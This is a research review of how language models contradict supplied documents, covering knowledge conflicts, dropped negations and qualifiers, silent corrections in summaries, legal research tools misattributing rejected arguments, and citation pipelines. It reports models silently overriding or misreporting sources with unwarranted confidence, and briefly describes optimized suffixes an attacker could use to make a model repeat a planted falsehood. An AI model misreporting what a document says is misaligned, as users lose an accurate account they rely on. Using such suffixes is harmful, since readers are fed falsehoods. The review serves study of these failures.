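With its suffix added, Llama gave the passage's answer in 100% of the cases where it had previously rejected that answer, and Mistral and Gemma did so in 98%. The rates were 88–95% on real web passages with one altered name. A plain instruction sometimes worked about as well. The best of ten wordings reached 96% for Llama and 99% for Gemma, but only 69% for Mistral. The worst reached 40–66%. The suffix far outperformed a decoding method that favors the context.

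To test whether the suffix itself contained the answer, the researchers changed the passage and kept the suffix the same. When they blanked out the false answer, the models gave it only 12–15% of the time. When they replaced it with a different name, such as Siemens in place of the BBC, the models gave the new name 59–90% of the time. The suffix therefore worked mainly by increasing the passage's influence. This suggests that the models could already extract the passage's answer, but that trained knowledge had outweighed it.

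The effect usually did not last. When the researchers repeated the question in the next turn, Llama kept the passage's answer only 17% of the time and Gemma 32%. Finding a suffix also requires access to the model's parameters. An attacker could use one to make a model repeat a planted falsehood.

If a model openly rejects a passage, the user still learns what the passage says, so the model hasn't reversed it. Some answers were less clear. When a passage claimed that the BBC develops Adobe Illustrator, a drawing program, Llama replied that Adobe develops it but that the BBC had been involved in creating it. This answer matches neither the passage nor the program's history.

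### Copying and injection inside the model

Attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer of a model also has a feed-forward part, which processes the numbers for each token separately. Both parts add their results to the token's list of numbers, and the final list determines which token comes next. If we ignore some rescaling and the starting values, the preference for "Apple" over "BBC" is a sum over the layers:

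log [P(Apple) / P(BBC)] ≈ Σ_l (a_l + f_l)

Here a_l is what attention in layer l adds in favor of Apple, and f_l is what the feed-forward part adds. Suppose attention adds −3 in total, because it brings "BBC" forward from the passage, while the feed-forward parts add +4 from trained knowledge. The sum is +1, so the odds of Apple over BBC are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1.

Jeripity Venkata describes a mechanism proposed in *ReDeEP* (2025), by Sun, Zang and colleagues, that combines two faults. Attention heads, the separate sets of attention weights within a layer, fail to carry the text they attended to into the answer, and the feed-forward layers add too much trained knowledge. In the illustration, the first fault would weaken the −3 and the second would strengthen the +4. Jeripity Venkata calls both faults "causally validated", meaning that experiments changed these components and observed the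 effect on the output.

Other findings don't fit such a neat division. Jeripity Venkata also cites Jin and colleagues (2024), who found that some attention heads mainly promote memorized answers while others mainly promote answers from the context, so trained knowledge can enter through attention too. Augenstein's group removed most of the neurons in the feed-forward layers it examined, and the model's predictions changed little. That is hard to explain if those neurons hold most of what the model learned.

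Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, studied a smaller conflict, in which a text gives a familiar word a new meaning. For example, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model must name a related word. The glossary favors "forest", while the ordinary meaning favors "hospital". Compared with a control in which the glossary redefined a neutral word, the familiar word lowered the odds in favor of the glossary's answer in all 11 models tested, by an average factor of 4 to 15 depending on the model.

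This effect doesn't have to produce a wrong answer. In one model, the odds still favored "forest" over "hospital" by about 3,000 to 1. A test that scores only answers would miss the influence of the ordinary meaning.

To locate the effect, Wang copied internal values from the control into the conflicting text in five small models. Copying them at the redefined word, its new meaning and the word in the question restored 92–106% of the lost preference. Less of the preference returned when the values for the new meaning came from an unrelated example. The score for the familiar answer still fell, but the score for the glossary's answer fell much more than it had with the matching values. Suppressing the familiar answer is therefore not enough, and the model also has to preserve what the text says, which fits the copying half of the proposed mechanism.

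Wang ran this part of the study only on words redefined as their opposites, such as "small" meaning "big". These redefinitions resemble a reversal, but they showed the weakest interference of the four kinds, and were the only kind in which a stronger familiar association didn't predict more interference.

The evidence that the text and trained knowledge compete is stronger than the evidence for where in the model they compete. None of these experiments traced how a model produced a sentence that reversed what a long document said. Outside researchers also can't examine the internal values of proprietary models, so the mechanism remains untested in the tools most people use.

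### Silent corrections

A model can override a document unnoticed more easily in a summary than in an answer to a direct question. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that replace a source's errors with the truth. In their example, a student's essay describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period, but the summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. A teacher who read only the summary would think the student had got it right.

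The summary is true, but it reverses what the document says. This matters whenever the reader needs to find the error, as when a lawyer looks for false statements in a witness's account. It matters even more when the document is right and the model's knowledge is out of date.

The researchers altered names and similar terms in 1,000 Wikipedia texts in two ways. One was to add random noise to the list of numbers that represents a term and substitute the nearest word, which might turn "Einstein" into "Bohr". The other was to have GPT-4o choose a plausible replacement of the same type. They then asked eight models to summarize the texts. If a summary contained the original term and not the altered one, they counted it as a harmful correction.

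GPT-4.1 restored 5.9% of the terms altered with noise and 2.5% of those GPT-4o had replaced. These percentages look small because summaries left out about 80% of the altered terms. The table, calculated from Li and colleagues' results, counts only terms that a summary mentioned, in either their original or altered form.

| Share of mentioned terms that the summary silently corrected (%) | Altered with noise | Replaced by GPT-4o |
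|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 | 5 |

These figures come closer than most to a rate of reversals, but they cover only altered terms, and the scoring is crude. Trained knowledge may also not explain every correction. If the rest of the essay mentions Chinese rulers and disciples, a model could infer from the essay itself that "US" is wrong. The noise method may produce odd words that look like typos, which would help explain its higher rates.

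Li and colleagues conclude that larger models make more of these corrections. GPT-4o made them more often than GPT-4o-mini, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama more often than the 1-billion-parameter one. But o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, had the highest rate, so size isn't the only factor.

A term's position in the text also mattered. With noise, GPT-4o corrected 11.8% of altered terms in the first quarter of a text and 1.0% in the last quarter. Most of that difference arose because summaries mention early terms more often. Among terms that a summary mentioned, GPT-4o corrected about 41% in the first quarter and 21% in the last.

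An instruction to use only the given text roughly halved the rate for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

### Why an unusual position is most at risk

Suppose nearly everything a model saw in training says that a treatment helps patients, and a user supplies a paper which concludes that it harms them. The following numbers are invented as an illustration. Training has left the model with odds of 999 to 1 in favor of the familiar view. The passage counts 50 to 1 against that view, meaning that it would be 50 times as likely to appear if the treatment were harmful. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the weight of the evidence:

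999 × 1/50 ≈ 20

The odds are still about 20 to 1 for the familiar view, a probability of about 95%. If the starting odds had been only 9 to 1, the same passage would have reduced that probability to about 15%. A passage clear enough to settle an open question can therefore fail to overturn a well-established view.

As a judgment about the treatment, 95% might be reasonable, since one paper seldom overturns a large body of research. But the user asked what the paper concludes, and a plain statement of its conclusion should settle that almost completely, however surprising it is. A reversal occurs when the model answers the question about the treatment instead of the question about the paper.

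Models don't carry out this calculation explicitly. Wang mentions a theory that treats a model's use of its context as a form of Bayesian updating, and some of the evidence fits it. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five frontier models documents that contradicted facts the models could reliably state. The models adopted the document's answer in most cases on two of three question sets, but not on FaithEval, which contains openly counterfactual claims. Among the researchers' own documents, the models most often accepted those on psychology, whose false claims were highly plausible.

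Other evidence fits the theory less well. Li and colleagues increased the noise in their alterations and found no statistically significant rise in corrections. Augenstein reports that documents override unchanging facts more easily than changing ones, the opposite of what the simplest version of the theory predicts. In *Three Regimes*, changing the instruction had a larger effect than the fame of the subject, so the question a user asks can matter more than the starting odds.

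### Why the wrong sentence sounds certain

A model computes the probability of the next token, not the probability that the document supports the finished sentence. Suppose it assigns 60% to a token that begins the reversed statement and 40% to one that begins the correct statement. The software picks the more probable token. Each of the next 19 tokens then has a probability of 98%, because the rest of the sentence follows naturally from the first. The geometric mean probability per token is about 96%, even though the model gave the correct statement's first token a 40% probability.

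The reader doesn't even see the 60%, because the software normally shows only the chosen words and not their probabilities. A sentence that began with a close choice reads like any other. A hedge such as "probably" appears only if the model generates that word too.

Sometimes the probabilities show no sign of uncertainty either. If trained knowledge outweighs the text, as in the treatment example, the model might assign 95% to the wrong version from the start. That number could be a good estimate of whether the treatment helps, but it would be useless for judging what the paper says.

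Common tests also give developers little reason to train models to express doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most of them award one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is always better than admitting ignorance. They suggest stating a confidence threshold t in the test and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score is then

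p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

This argument applies to errors of all kinds, and it best explains why an unsure model guesses confidently. It doesn't explain a reversal to which the model assigns a 95% probability. Even a test that penalized wrong answers would discourage such a reversal only if it graded the answer against the document rather than against the facts.

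Longpre and colleagues tested whether a model becomes less confident when a passage contradicts its answer, by comparing the answer's probability before and after they altered the passage. When the model kept its original answer despite the new text, its confidence was lower in 62–76% of cases, depending on the questions. In the other 24–38%, it was at least as confident as when the passage had supported that answer. A warning based on lower confidence would therefore miss many contradictions, and it would require probabilities that readers can't usually see. The evidence is also limited to T5 models from 2021.

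Luo and colleagues measured how often current models mention a conflict between a document and their trained knowledge. Every document in the test contradicted what the models could state without it, but only about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict. Warnings were rarest for the plausible psychology documents. Most of the answers without a warning repeated the false document, so they weren't reversals. Models that did flag the conflict were much more likely to keep their trained answer, which suggests that a model is more likely to warn readers when it overrides a document than when it agrees with it.

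Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their written reasoning than in their answers. Chat interfaces often hide that reasoning, so a reader may see only a confident answer even when the reasoning noted the problem. Luo and colleagues didn't ask the models how sure they were that the document said what they reported, which a reader would need to know to catch a reversal.

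## Lost negations and views credited to the wrong party

A model can reverse what a document says even when nothing in the document conflicts with what the model learned in training. It may lose a "not", drop an exception, or credit the author with a view that the author describes only to reject. Researchers have studied lost negations mostly in single sentences. The best evidence on rejected views comes from legal research tools, because court opinions have to set out the losing side's case.

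### Questions containing "not"

Asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", language models often answer "Madrid". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions about facts, logic puzzles and pictures from six existing test sets. When eight models had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one between 37% and 71% of the time, depending on the model and averaged over the test sets. The rate was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so the problem isn't confined to small or old models.

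When the models changed their answer, the new one was of the right kind, such as another city, in 87–98% of cases. They repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. That is odd, because a person who is sure about Madrid should find it easier to exclude. Each model also tended to give certain answers to negated questions, and it was especially likely to fail when the question ruled out one of them.

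Some of the repeated answers may be reasonable, because people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model may treat the "not" as a typo. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but such questions can still be unnatural. The same mistake can also reverse what a document says when the question is ordinary. If a user asks which treatments an insurance policy does not cover, and the model lists covered treatments, the answer is the opposite of what the policy states.

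### A signal that is too weak

To find out why the "not" fails, Yoon and colleagues examined four open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 12B. They traced how "not" affects the last token of the question, where the model predicts its answer. The effect was mostly indirect. The "not" first changed the model's internal values for the words that name the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and in the middle layers those words then influenced the last token.

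At the last token, the negation changed the model's numbers in a similar direction whatever the question was about. When the researchers subtracted the average change from questions that the model had handled correctly, the model went back to its original answer in up to 49% of cases. The change caused by the negation has several effects in later layers: some attention heads bring forward less information from "Spain", others strengthen the idea of a city, and parts of the feed-forward layers promote a particular city, such as Paris. The model weakens one answer and strengthens a habitual substitute, without using "Madrid" to work out what to exclude.

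When the model failed, the same changes occurred but were smaller. Adding the negation reduced the share of one head's attention that went to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Doubling the negation's effect on selected feed-forward components corrected about 41% of the failures, so a weak negation signal explains many of them but probably not all.

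Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, also found a mechanism that works but is outweighed by something else. They gave six open models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", and the same sentences without the negation. For each pair, they chose two candidate answers, one right for each version, and compared them by the logarithm of their odds, as in the earlier example of Apple and the BBC.

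Suppose the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for "dog" to its probability for "bird" is −4 after "An animal that can fly is a" and −1 after "An animal that cannot fly is a". The negation has made "dog" more likely relative to "bird", but the logarithm is still below zero, so "bird" remains the more likely word.

This kind of near miss was common. The models preferred the right answer for 92–97% of the positive sentences but only 45–58% of the negated ones, where guessing would score 50%. Yet the negation moved the odds in the right direction for 95–98% of the pairs, though often not far enough to change the preferred answer. A developer who looked only at the answers might wrongly conclude that the models ignored "not".

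The competing influence came largely from attention heads in the later layers, which promote words that usually go with the topic. "Bird" goes with "fly" whether or not the sentence contains "not". Zhou and colleagues traced this tendency to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They then blocked the later heads from bringing in information from earlier words, apart from the meaningless marker that opens every text. Accuracy on negated sentences rose to 64–69%, so about a third of the answers were still wrong. These are the best results from trying every possible starting layer, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

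The two studies disagree about what the working mechanism does. According to Zhou and colleagues, a model mainly builds a new concept, turning "not gas" into something close to "solid" or "liquid", and suppressing "gas" matters less. Yoon and colleagues found that the model suppresses the negated concept and uses a stock substitute. The different test sentences may explain the disagreement. "Not a gas" leaves very few possibilities, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city, so there is no obvious concept to build.

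Training can strengthen the signal. Yoon and colleagues computed target scores for each possible next token:

target = s(original) + β · [s(negated) − s(original)]

Here s is the model's score for a token after the original or the negated question. With β = 1, the target matches the model's existing behavior, and a larger β exaggerates the effect of "not". For each question, the researchers picked the smallest β that put another answer ahead of the original one by a required margin. The margin was wider if the model had been more confident. Training Gemma 3 12B to match these targets cut its rate of repeated answers from 53% to 15% on five test sets not used in training. Its scores on the original questions and on general tests barely changed.

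Conventional training on example answers reduced repetition about as much. But on the test set used for training, the model then gave the same stock answer to about 92% of the questions in each category. A model can therefore do well on a negation test without learning to work out what "not" excludes.

### From one sentence to a long document

These failure rates don't carry over to documents. The answer to a test question depends on one word, while a document usually repeats its point. A court that rejects an argument gives reasons, answers objections and announces who won, so a model that misses one "not" still has other evidence of the outcome. The tests also put the negation in a different place. Yoon's puts it in the question, and Zhou's puts it in a sentence that the model has to complete from general knowledge. Neither study asked a model to report what a text denies.

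A document is harder in other ways. Its negations take more forms than "not", as in "we find no support for" or "the panel declined to adopt". A sentence can also contain more than one, and a model that reads "it is not true that the drug failed" has to combine them. The mechanism that Yoon and Zhou describe is general enough to matter here, since a "not" in a document also has to outweigh the usual associations between words. But neither study addresses how often it fails to do so in a 50-page report.

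The wording of the user's question is another source of error. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models with yes-or-no questions about what follows from short statements containing words such as "probably" and "might". Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between ways of phrasing the negation in a question that the researchers treat as identical in meaning. Part of this gap may come from English itself, because "Is it not correct that he might come?" sounds like an invitation to say yes, while "Is it incorrect that he might come?" does not.

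Most of the models also tended to answer "yes" or tended to answer "no" regardless of the logic. To expose this, Hasan and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy where "yes" was right or its accuracy where "no" was right, whichever was lower. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of a balanced test right but scores zero on this measure. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance. If a model with a strong tendency to answer "yes" behaved the same way with documents, it would answer "yes" when asked whether a report recommends surgery, even when the report advises against it.

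### Exceptions and qualifiers

A summary can keep every "not" and still reverse a rule by leaving out an exception. Suppose a lease contains this sentence:

> The tenant may not keep a pet unless the landlord agrees in writing.

Suppose a lease contains the clause "The tenant may not keep a pet without the landlord's written agreement," and a model shortens it to "The tenant may not keep a pet." The shorter sentence is right for a tenant who has no written agreement, but it is the opposite of what the lease provides for a tenant who has one. It looks like a faithful extract because every word comes from the lease.

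In a long contract, the exception may also be far from the rule. For example, clause 4 of a lease might ban pets and clause 31 exempt guide dogs. A tool that retrieves only clause 4 will report the ban accurately but wrongly tell a blind tenant that guide dogs aren't allowed.

*Hallucination-Free?*, the Stanford-led study of legal research tools, gives examples of both kinds of mistake with qualifiers. They come from Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters chatbot that answers from articles by the company's own lawyers. One answer concerned dying declarations, which are statements people make about the cause of their death when they expect to die. The federal rule admits them only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases, so it does not admit them in a robbery trial. The tool reversed this by writing that the provision "could theoretically apply to any case" that met its conditions.

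In the other example, the tool added a restriction instead of removing one. A federal statute lets people sue the government over certain wrongs by law enforcement officers. The tool wrote that the statute applies only if the officers are searching, seizing evidence or making arrests. The article it cited states that the act "need not occur while the officer is searching, seizing, or arresting".

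Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often summaries lose the limits on a scientific claim. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, mostly of abstracts from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*, and looked for three kinds of broad conclusion. The first drops the quantity, so "some patients" becomes "patients". The second changes the past tense, which describes one sample, to the present tense, which seems to describe everyone. The third turns a finding into a recommendation.

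Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did.

| Summaries with a broad conclusion, out of 100 | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made four of these five models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of medical research. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero cut the odds by 76%. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and the results differ too much between companies to predict how a current model would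 do.

A summary that broadens a paper's claim usually makes the claim unsupported rather than reversing it. If a paper reports that patients in a trial recovered faster on a drug, and the summary states that the drug speeds recovery, the paper neither establishes nor contradicts the summary. But if the paper also reports that the drug slowed recovery in patients over 65, the summary reverses the finding for a 70-year-old reader.

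Even then, the meaning is open to dispute, because sentences without a word like "some" or "all" are vague. As Peters and Chin-Yee point out, "children like sweets" might mean some children, most or all. A strict grader might pass "the drug speeds recovery" as true of patients in general, but an older patient would still take it as advice to use the drug.

### Views that a document states in order to reject them

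A long argument has to describe the positions it opposes. A court opinion sets out the facts, the lower court's ruling, both sides' arguments and perhaps the text of a disputed statute before it gives its own conclusion. Scientific papers describe theories that their data contradict, and policy reports describe options they advise against. A careful author also states an opposing view fully and fairly, often in words its supporters would accept.

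A rejected view is easy to mistake for the author's when the words that attribute or reject it are far away. A phrase like "the defendant argues that" changes how to read the claims it covers, much as "not" changes the meaning of a verb. But "not" is usually next to the word it affects, while the attribution may cover three paragraphs and appear only in the first. The rejection may be as short as "We disagree" and come pages later.

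Suppose an opinion spends eight paragraphs on a losing argument and two on rejecting it, and a search tool passes three of the ten to the model. If it picked them at random, the chance that all three came from the losing argument would be

(8/10) × (7/9) × (6/8) ≈ 47%

Real search tools favor passages that resemble the question, which may make this error more likely when the user phrases the question in the terms of a view the document rejects. If that view is also the familiar one, the model's training biases it toward the same mistake.

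### The Stanford test of legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?*, the study that reported the *Robers* answer, has the most detailed evidence on this kind of error. Researchers from Stanford and Yale put 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI between March and May 2024, and to GPT-4 with no documents for comparison. They had registered the questions publicly in advance, so they couldn't choose them afterwards to make the tools look bad.

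Eighty questions covered general legal research, including some from bar exam practice. Seventy depended on the place or date, such as those about overturned precedents. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers pasted each question into the tools by hand and graded every answer themselves. A fourth person independently graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the final grade 85% of the time.

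Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers with valid citations to 65% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool to about 42%. Ask Practical Law AI did so for only about 20%, because it refused to answer or gave no proper citation for most of the rest. GPT-4, answering without documents, hallucinated more than any of them. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, so they had more chances to contain a mistake.

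These rates cover errors of all kinds, and the study doesn't count reversals separately. It prints 20 faulty answers with explanations, which can help show where in an opinion a reversed statement came from. The researchers chose these answers as illustrations, so the share of reversals among them can't be used to estimate how common reversals are.

#### A litigant's position given as the court's

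In *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* (2023), a federal appeals court rejected a defendant's argument that a federal sentencing statute was unconstitutional. Westlaw's tool reported that the court had recognized the statute as unconstitutional. According to *Hallucination-Free?*, the appeals court discussed an earlier Supreme Court decision against one application of one subsection, and the tool extended that decision to the whole section, which may also have contributed to the error.

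Westlaw's tool also claimed that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognized players' intellectual property in things they made in the online game *Second Life*. The passage describes an announcement by Linden, the defendant, which ran the game. The court took no position, so the tool's claim is unsupported rather than a reversal. Crediting a party's view to the court can produce either error, depending on whether the court rejected that view.

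#### A lower court's ruling given after a higher court had overturned it

An appeals court has to describe the ruling it reviews, so every reversal contains the overturned result. In *Doo v. Packwood* (1968), a trial court had refused to enforce a ban on running a grocery store in a building, and a California appeals court reversed that decision. Westlaw's tool cited the case as an example of an unenforceable ban. In *Chizmar v. Mackie* (1995), a trial court had ruled out damages for emotional harm from a misdiagnosis. The Alaska Supreme Court reversed that ruling and let a jury decide, but the tool attributed the trial court's view to the Supreme Court.

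A court can also overturn itself. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a program had unconstitutionally taken the interest on clients' money in lawyers' trust accounts. A larger group of the court's judges then overruled the panel. Westlaw's tool presented the panel's view as the Ninth Circuit's holding, which it had been until the larger group ruled.

The researchers also saw Westlaw's tool repeat points from overruled cases without citing any case. They suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and blocked those that Westlaw's database flags as bad law. If so, this safeguard left the error in the text but removed the citation, which was the reader's best clue to it.

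#### A law recited from the case that struck it down

A court has to quote or describe a statute before it can strike it down. In *Byrd v. State* (2023), the Missouri Supreme Court struck down an act that made unauthorized camping on state land a misdemeanor. Lexis+ AI presented the ban as current law and cited *Byrd* for it. Even if the tool described the act accurately, it reversed the meaning of the opinion by omitting that the court had struck the act down.

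*People v. Lopez* overturned the same court's decision in *Arturo D.*, which had let police search a car for a driver's missing identification documents. Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.* as still good law and cited *Lopez* as support.

Ask Practical Law AI reversed a point that its source made in two sentences. The tool answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, a region of the southern United States. The article it cited first describes the federal ban and then, after a "However", reports that the Fifth Circuit's appeals court had found the ban unconstitutional. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in June 2024, after the test, which brought the law closer to the tool's answer, but the answer still contradicted the article.

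The study doesn't explain some reversals, including the one in *Robers*. Another unexplained reversal concerns *FCC v. Fox* (2009). The Supreme Court upheld the broadcasting regulator's policy on isolated swearwords, rejecting a claim that it was "arbitrary and capricious", but Westlaw's tool stated that the policy was arbitrary and capricious.

### Poor search or poor reading

Each tool listed the documents it had retrieved, so the researchers could compare those documents with the answers and suggest likely causes. The table from *Hallucination-Free?* covers all hallucinated answers, not just reversals, and one answer can have several causes.

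| Contributing cause (% of hallucinated answers) | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to find the most relevant sources | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| Source that doesn't apply, for example because a court overruled it | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| Error in reading or reasoning | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Westlaw's tool often found useful documents but misread them, so better search alone would have prevented only a minority of its errors. Lexis+ AI had more trouble finding the right documents. The tools don't show which passages reached the model, so some apparent misreadings may have been search failures.

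The last row is surprisingly low. The tools also did better on questions with a false premise than on any other kind. Lexis+ AI, for example, corrected a user who wanted a case showing that negligence by officials can violate due process. A tendency to agree with the user therefore explains few of these errors. This is weak evidence against the idea that Westlaw's tool reversed *Robers* by turning the question into a statement, though a neutral question isn't the same as one with a false premise.

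### The vendors' replies and later versions

Both companies disputed the findings. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in an online journal on legal research, collects their replies from other reports. Thomson Reuters said its own tests showed a lower hallucination rate and offered to work with Stanford on benchmarks. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool and said its promise was "not perfection", only that all linked citations were free of hallucination. If that promise is read as narrowly as before, it doesn't rule out reversals.

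Some of the criticism is fair. The researchers first tested Ask Practical Law AI because only law firms could use Westlaw's main AI tool, which they added later. They also deliberately chose difficult questions, so their rates don't describe ordinary legal work. But LLRX quotes a legal technology blog's complaint that the companies responded with unpublished internal data. Without the questions and grading rules, outsiders can't tell whether the companies counted a misread holding as a hallucination. One Thomson Reuters executive quoted in the Stanford study appeared to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations.

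The study is too old to provide error rates for current products. LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025, Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel that August, and the models behind such tools have improved greatly since GPT-4. Repeating the 202 questions on the current versions would settle much of the argument, especially if the graders marked reversals separately.

Court rulings show that serious errors continue, but not how often they occur. LLRX describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit criticized a lawyer in April 2026 over a brief prepared with the AI tool CoCounsel. The brief, apparently produced after August 2025, cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The lawyer had left the checking to his staff.

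### Criticism in scientific citations

Models may also make a disagreement sound milder, or turn it into agreement, when they write their own citations. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,746 papers from leading 2025 conferences on language technology. They removed about 64,000 sentences containing citations and had six models fill the gaps. Each model saw the surrounding sentences, the paper's title and the section heading, and had to write a new sentence and suggest real papers to cite. Another model then labeled each original and new sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it.

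Human authors wrote contrasting citations 19% of the time, and the models did so 11–17% of the time. When the human sentence was contrasting, the model's sentence was also contrasting in only 35–51% of cases and supportive in 13–31%. The opposite change, from support to contrast, occurred in 4–8%. A second labeling model found even fewer contrasting citations in the models' text.

These results don't show that the models misread criticism. The models never saw the original sentence and often cited a different paper, and praising one paper doesn't reverse criticism of another. The surrounding text also had some influence on what they wrote. Without it, only about 11–17% of the contrasting citations would have stayed contrasting, the rate at which the models wrote such citations overall. GPT-5.1 wrote supportive sentences in 29% of the places where humans had disagreed with the cited work,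 compared with 41% across all citations.

The results show that models tend to write as if researchers agree when the context leaves the tone open. The difference between models and human authors was clear in discussion sections, where humans wrote more contrasting citations than in the rest of their papers and all the models wrote fewer. A reader who asks a model how one paper evaluates another needs to know whether this tendency persists when the critical sentence is in the context. Testing that would require leaving the sentence in.

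## How a citation gets attached to a sentence

The software that adds a citation may only look for a passage similar to the sentence, rather than record where the sentence came from. When a sentence reverses what a document says, the software often cites the passage the sentence contradicts, because that passage covers the same subject in nearly the same words.

Developers attach citations to sentences in three main ways. The model can write citation marks as it writes its answer, a second pass can match the finished sentences to passages, or the system can select quotations first and write the answer from them.

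### Citation marks written with the answer

Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a system of the first kind. Software cuts a PDF or text file into sentences and passes them to Claude with the user's question. As Claude writes its answer, it outputs citations in a fixed format. Software then looks up the sentences each citation refers to and copies their text next to the claim.

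Software copies the cited text from the document, so the model can't misquote it. In a version of the page from May 2026, Anthropic guaranteed that citations would contain "valid pointers to the provided documents". Anthropic also states in a guide with sample code that the feature won't return citations to documents or locations the user didn't provide. These promises cover only the pointer and don't ensure that a claim has one. In the current documentation, Anthropic tells developers who extract data from documents to check that each value came with a citation.

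The sample document on that page reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." Suppose Claude answered that the grass is not green and cited the first sentence. The response would contain that claim and a citation with the words "The grass is green", the document's number and title, and the positions of the quote's first and last characters. Every detail in the citation would be correct, but the format has no field for whether the cited text supports or contradicts the claim.

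The model predicts a citation mark from the same context as the rest of its answer. If the mark comes at the end of a sentence, the model has already written the claim when it picks the passage, so picking the right passage doesn't change the claim.

### Citations added after the answer

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, describes two citation settings in its documentation, *RAG Citations*. In "fast" mode, the model writes citations into the answer as it goes. In "accurate" mode, the default, it finishes the whole answer and then adds citations to particular stretches of text. Cohere says that accurate mode matches citations more precisely to the words of the answer, and that fast mode makes citations slightly less relevant. Neither setting rules out a reversal, because a highly relevant passage can still contradict the sentence that cites it.

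Developers can build a second pass themselves. LangChain's guide *How to get a RAG application to add citations* lists five methods and suggests using the first that works. The last method calls a model a second time to add citations to a finished answer. A version that needs less compute turns each sentence of the answer into an embedding and cites the passage whose embedding is most similar.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls citations unfaithful by design if a separate search finds them after the model has written the answer. Such a citation can't show how the model arrived at the sentence. The Stanford researchers suspected that Westlaw's legal tool added its citations this way.

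A reversed sentence gets through easily because the second pass starts from the finished sentence and looks for its source. If the program can only return passages, it cannot report that the document contradicts the claim. A language model doing the same job might detect the contradiction, but only if its instructions allow it to reject the sentence as well as annotate it.

### Quotations selected first

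In the third design, the system picks out quotations first, and the model then writes its answer from them and cites them. Software can copy the quotations straight from the source, a technique that Matt Yeung calls Deterministic Quoting and that the programmer Simon Willison describes on his weblog. Copying them this way guarantees that the quotations are genuine, but not that the sentences written from them are accurate.

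A reversal can happen at either step. The system might select Robers' argument without the words that attribute it to him. Or it might select the Court's holding, and the model might drop the "not" when restating it. Working from a few quotations may still reduce errors, since the model has less text to misread. But the experiments with altered passages showed that models sometimes contradict even a short text.

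Choosing evidence first also doesn't ensure that the model cites all of it. Wallat and colleagues tested Cohere's Command R+, which, before writing an answer, predicted which retrieved passages it would cite. It cited all of those passages in 820 of 1,430 answers and only some of them in 522, though leaving out a passage isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Why the contradicted passage is the best match

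Suppose an article contains the sentence "Polar bear DNA may not help fight obesity", and a model's summary drops the "not". A simple matching program could compare sentences by the words they share. If no word occurs twice in a sentence, the usual measure is

similarity = shared words / √(words in sentence 1 × words in sentence 2)

All seven words of the summary's sentence occur in the article's eight-word sentence, so the similarity is 7/√56, or about 0.94. Suppose a second article supports the summary in different words: "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". That sentence also has eight words but shares only five with the summary, so its similarity is 5/√56, or about 0.67. The program would cite the article that denies the claim instead of the one that supports it.

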